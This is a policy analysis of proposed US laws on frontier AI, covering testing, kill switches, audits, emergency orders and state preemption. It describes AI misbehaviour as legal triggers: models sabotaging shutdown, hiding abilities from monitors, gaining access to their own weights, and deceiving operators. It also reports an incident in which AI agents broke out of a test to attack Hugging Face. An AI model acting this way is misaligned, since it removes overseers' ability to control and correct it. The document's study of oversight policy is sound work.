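A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take less than 4% of that, so the developer might pay it to keep a valuable product on sale. A daily fine of $10 million would take 37%, and one of $20 million would take 73%. The $1 million in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a minimum, however, so a court could impose a larger fine.

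### Compulsory tests without a veto

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses the early-warning argument most directly. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ scientists with security clearances, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Testers would attack each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers, and the developer would get a formal report. A company would have to take part once it took steps to start a training run, so officials could ask questions long before the model was ready.

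The bill requires a developer to take part in the tests but not to pass them, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the fine as applying to tools that operate without government clearance. A company that had supplied everything the department asked for could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

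Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme partly to help Congress decide what should come next. Within 360 days, the department would have to use its test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. These provisions partly answer Scott Kupor's objection to basing rules on a fixed set of knowledge. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which gives companies reason to fear what the programme might lead to.

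The competition objection still has force because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. It also doesn't specify whether a company waiting to be tested counts as taking part. If officials decided that it didn't, a shortage of testers would prevent waiting companies from releasing their systems.

The bill could also make theft easier. It would let the department demand the weights, code and training data of every leading model. If the department kept copies, a foreign intelligence service could find them all in one place, and the bill has no rules for guarding them.

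### A shutdown power that waits for an accident

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different problem, that a company might be unable or unwilling to stop its own model. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. No existing law guarantees that companies can do this, said Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

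The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied.

A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) described a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. The Secretary must first find that a "covered incident" has occurred, and a dangerous capability alone does not count. An incident means one of these:

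- the model sabotages an instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it escapes control in some other way, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights

All of this must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording may exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cited, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. CISA could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but a company facing a $20 million daily fine would argue the opposite. A short amendment covering any test that affects outside systems would settle the question.

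The bill measures a model's size in dollars, so its reach depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 10²⁶ in the other two bills. If the price halved, the same $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and a model of the old size would fall below the threshold without being any safer. CISA could correct for this when it makes the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires.

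The competition objection is weak here because the bill doesn't delay releases or training runs until something has gone wrong. But it gives defenders no early warning, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It also does little about open-weight models, since it covers only companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or something similar.

An order would have no expiry date, unlike one under the FRONTIER Act. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies use could cause harm. CISA would have to consider that risk, and ways to move users to a backup, when it wrote its rules.

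### Audits and temporary orders

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act has three levels of duty. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control would both count as serious safety incidents.

A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally report every three months on risks from its internal use of models. Order 14409 does not cover internal use.

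The top group consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would get access to staff, systems and records, and report to the department and the company at least twice a year. Under the White House accord, by contrast, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

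The verifier would judge whether a company's plan is good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor checks whether the company followed it. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass if its expected benefits exceeded the disaster's expected cost of $1 billion. The company and its customers would receive most of those benefits, but the disaster could harm people who are neither. The standard is therefore a weak answer to the externality argument, though the duties to report incidents and admit a verifier are a better one.

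The bill also addresses the concern about arbitrary power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would have to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings.

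No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would rule out another export letter justified that way. But an official could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from China. The government reportedly justified the June export directive partly by the risk of "diversion", which might fall outside the clause. The Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would probably fall outside it too.

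The same clause would clash with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both as written. Homeland Security could not then order a shutdown in response to an imminent catastrophe, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

Several objections remain:

- **Secret knowledge.** The bill gives no role to the NSA and provides for no classified tests. A verifier could not judge what a model would do to a secret military network.
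- **Candour.** Unlike the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the bill has no rule against using a company's report as evidence in a lawsuit.
- **Efficient models.** The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law.
- **Verifiers' incentives.** A verifier could lose its licence for bad work, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

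After the summer's attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who supported the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose that on March 1 one of the largest developers finds that its new model can take over fully patched servers. The developer plans to give the model to 50 infrastructure companies on April 1, so they can repair their systems, and to release it to the public on May 1. Suppose also that both bills discussed below are in force and the agencies have written their rules.

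Order 14409 lets the developer ask the NSA director whether the model is covered, but doesn't require it to ask. If the director answers immediately, the developer may give officials access from March 2, 30 days before the partners get the model. If testers find that the model can disable a military network, they can try to persuade the developer to wait, but the order doesn't prevent a release on May 1.

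Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could have asked for information when training began. Giving the model to the 50 companies on April 1 would count as deployment because the model would leave the developer's custody, so the developer would have to be taking part in the programme by then. If it joined only on June 1, it would owe at least $61 million. The department could test the model against classified threats, but officials would need another law to stop the May 1 release, even if the results were bad.

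Under the FRONTIER Act, discovering the capability would not start the 72-hour clock, because a capability is not an incident. The developer would have to follow its own safety plan. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a report on the model by April 1, even if it kept the arrangement with its partners confidential.

The department might hear from the verifier sooner. If the verifier concludes on March 10 that the safeguards are inadequate and a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary by March 13. Suppose the Secretary gives the company a chance to fix the problem, is not satisfied, and serves a provisional order on March 20. If the company asks for a hearing on March 30, the Secretary must decide by April 29. If the company loses and the Secretary issues a final order that day, the order can last until July 28 without renewal.

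The Secretary could write the order so that the 50 companies still get the model and only the public release has to wait. Defenders would then have almost four months instead of one. A broader order could stop all work on the model for 130 days, longer than the 93-day lead over the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026. Other American developers could keep working, though, so the country would not lose 130 days. The company's main complaint would be that, until the final order on April 29, it could go to court only with a constitutional claim.

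The AI Kill Switch Act would have no effect on any of these dates unless the model had already caused an incident.

### Proposals for a broader system

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a law that would go further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This power would address the objection that tests without consequences achieve little, but it would also renew concerns that the government could abuse its authority. Court review would reduce that risk if judges could act before a delay ruined the company.

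The negotiators described the dangers differently. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks. A law limited to biological and nuclear threats would not cover cyberattacks, the danger that most worries the security agencies.

Cantwell published a six-point framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones, and that the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would report serious failures. One reportable event would be "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system improves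 itself or builds new models without human direction.

A committee aide suggested that security specialists could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This would match tests to expertise better than Order 14409 does. Continuous testing would also cover models that change after release. But the framework isn't a bill and doesn't specify penalties, so it's unclear how strong the duty would be or how much it would delay a release.

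Martijn Rasser's proposal to create a security review agency by statute answers the argument about arbitrary power. The agency would still need money, independence and staff who could evaluate the newest models.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, borrows hazard classes from nuclear regulation and proposes resident examiners. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. A similar scale for AI could place the heaviest duties on the most dangerous models, instead of treating all models above one computing threshold alike. But each model would need reliable testing before it could be assigned to a class.

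An examiner stationed inside a company could follow its work day to day, which answers the externality argument better than a review shortly before release. But examiners would struggle to keep up with fast-changing models and might become too close to the company they watch.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

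Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders wants to keep humans in control of systems smarter than they are, and a test of hacking skill would not show whether they can stay in control. But a pause would stop development itself, and by the formula given earlier, a one-year pause could erase the entire estimated lead of three to eight months unless China also paused.

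### Preemption as a security question

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws weaken the country against its rivals. A developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so one strict state could in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though it has no intelligence service or responsibility for foreign policy. Engineers and lawyers who prepare different reports for different states have less time for other work. Roll Call reported that Cruz has called for a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Sending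 details of a model's weaknesses to many state offices would also give spies more places to look for those details.

Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has enacted nothing that could replace them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws, though only California's was in force in December 2026. It took effect that January and requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster noted that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

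So far these laws overlap more than they conflict. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, provided its reports include what each state requires. Publishing a plan and reporting an incident hardly interrupt development, so by the earlier formula they reduce the lead only slightly. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states imposed conflicting tests or delayed releases for different periods.

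The state laws also have limits as security measures. State officials can't test a model against classified networks, and California's law doesn't let them stop a release. A federal statute could let federal officials do both.

Obernolte and Trahan changed their approach to preemption between June and July. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The draft would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content.

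Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor under AI regulation into a ceiling. A floor lets states respond to a new danger before Congress does, which a ceiling would prevent. The three-year limit would have eased this problem, because the states would have regained their power after that unless Congress acted again.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws would not expire, but they would cover fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. They could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could request the reports that developers file and could sue for penalties. That would help if a federal administration chose not to enforce the law, but it would also spread sensitive information among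 more offices.

The bill also risks leaving a gap between state and federal rules. Its ban on state rules would begin when it became law, but the federal duty to publish a safety plan would start a year later, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. The ban covers rules that impose "new" obligations, and a court would have to decide whether it spares laws already in force. If it does not, California developers would lose their state duties months before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the ban until the federal duties begin.

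The federal reporting duty would also cover fewer models than the ban on state reporting rules. The ban applies to incidents involving any AI model, while the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For example, a state could not adopt a new reporting rule for a smaller model trained on biological data, even though the federal duty would not cover that model.

In their September letter to the Senate, published by ARI, twenty advocacy groups asked for strong federal minimum standards that states could add to. Supporters of a single national standard could get much of what they want if the federal duties were at least as strict as the state duties they replaced. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this on incident reports and audits, and its emergency orders go further than California's law. It has no whistleblower protections, but it probably leaves California's in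 place, because its ban on state rules covers what developers disclose, not how they treat their staff.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by late September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November 3 election. Cruz said any markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election either and warned against smothering American innovation, according to Solender.

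Little time remains to pass these bills. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The election affects who chairs the committees and sets the agenda, and some Democrats had prepared for a majority. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party retook the House, and Cantwell's framework could have guided the Commerce Committee under a Democratic Senate.

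A change of chair would not remove the two largest obstacles, the Senate's 60-vote threshold for most bills and the president's veto. Either party can usually block a bill in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He might accept a narrow duty to report incidents, since his own task force has demanded such reports, but he would probably reject a power to block releases.

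The annual defense bill offers a way around some of these obstacles. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and presidents are reluctant to veto money for the military, so lawmakers try to attach measures that could not pass alone. In late 2025, Republican leaders considered using it to preempt state AI laws but gave up after opposition from both parties.

The text of this year's bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Defense bills can include legislation on other subjects, and this one contains a water-projects act and a forestry act alongside its defense and intelligence provisions. None of its nine divisions has AI in its title, though a short provision on AI would not need its own division.
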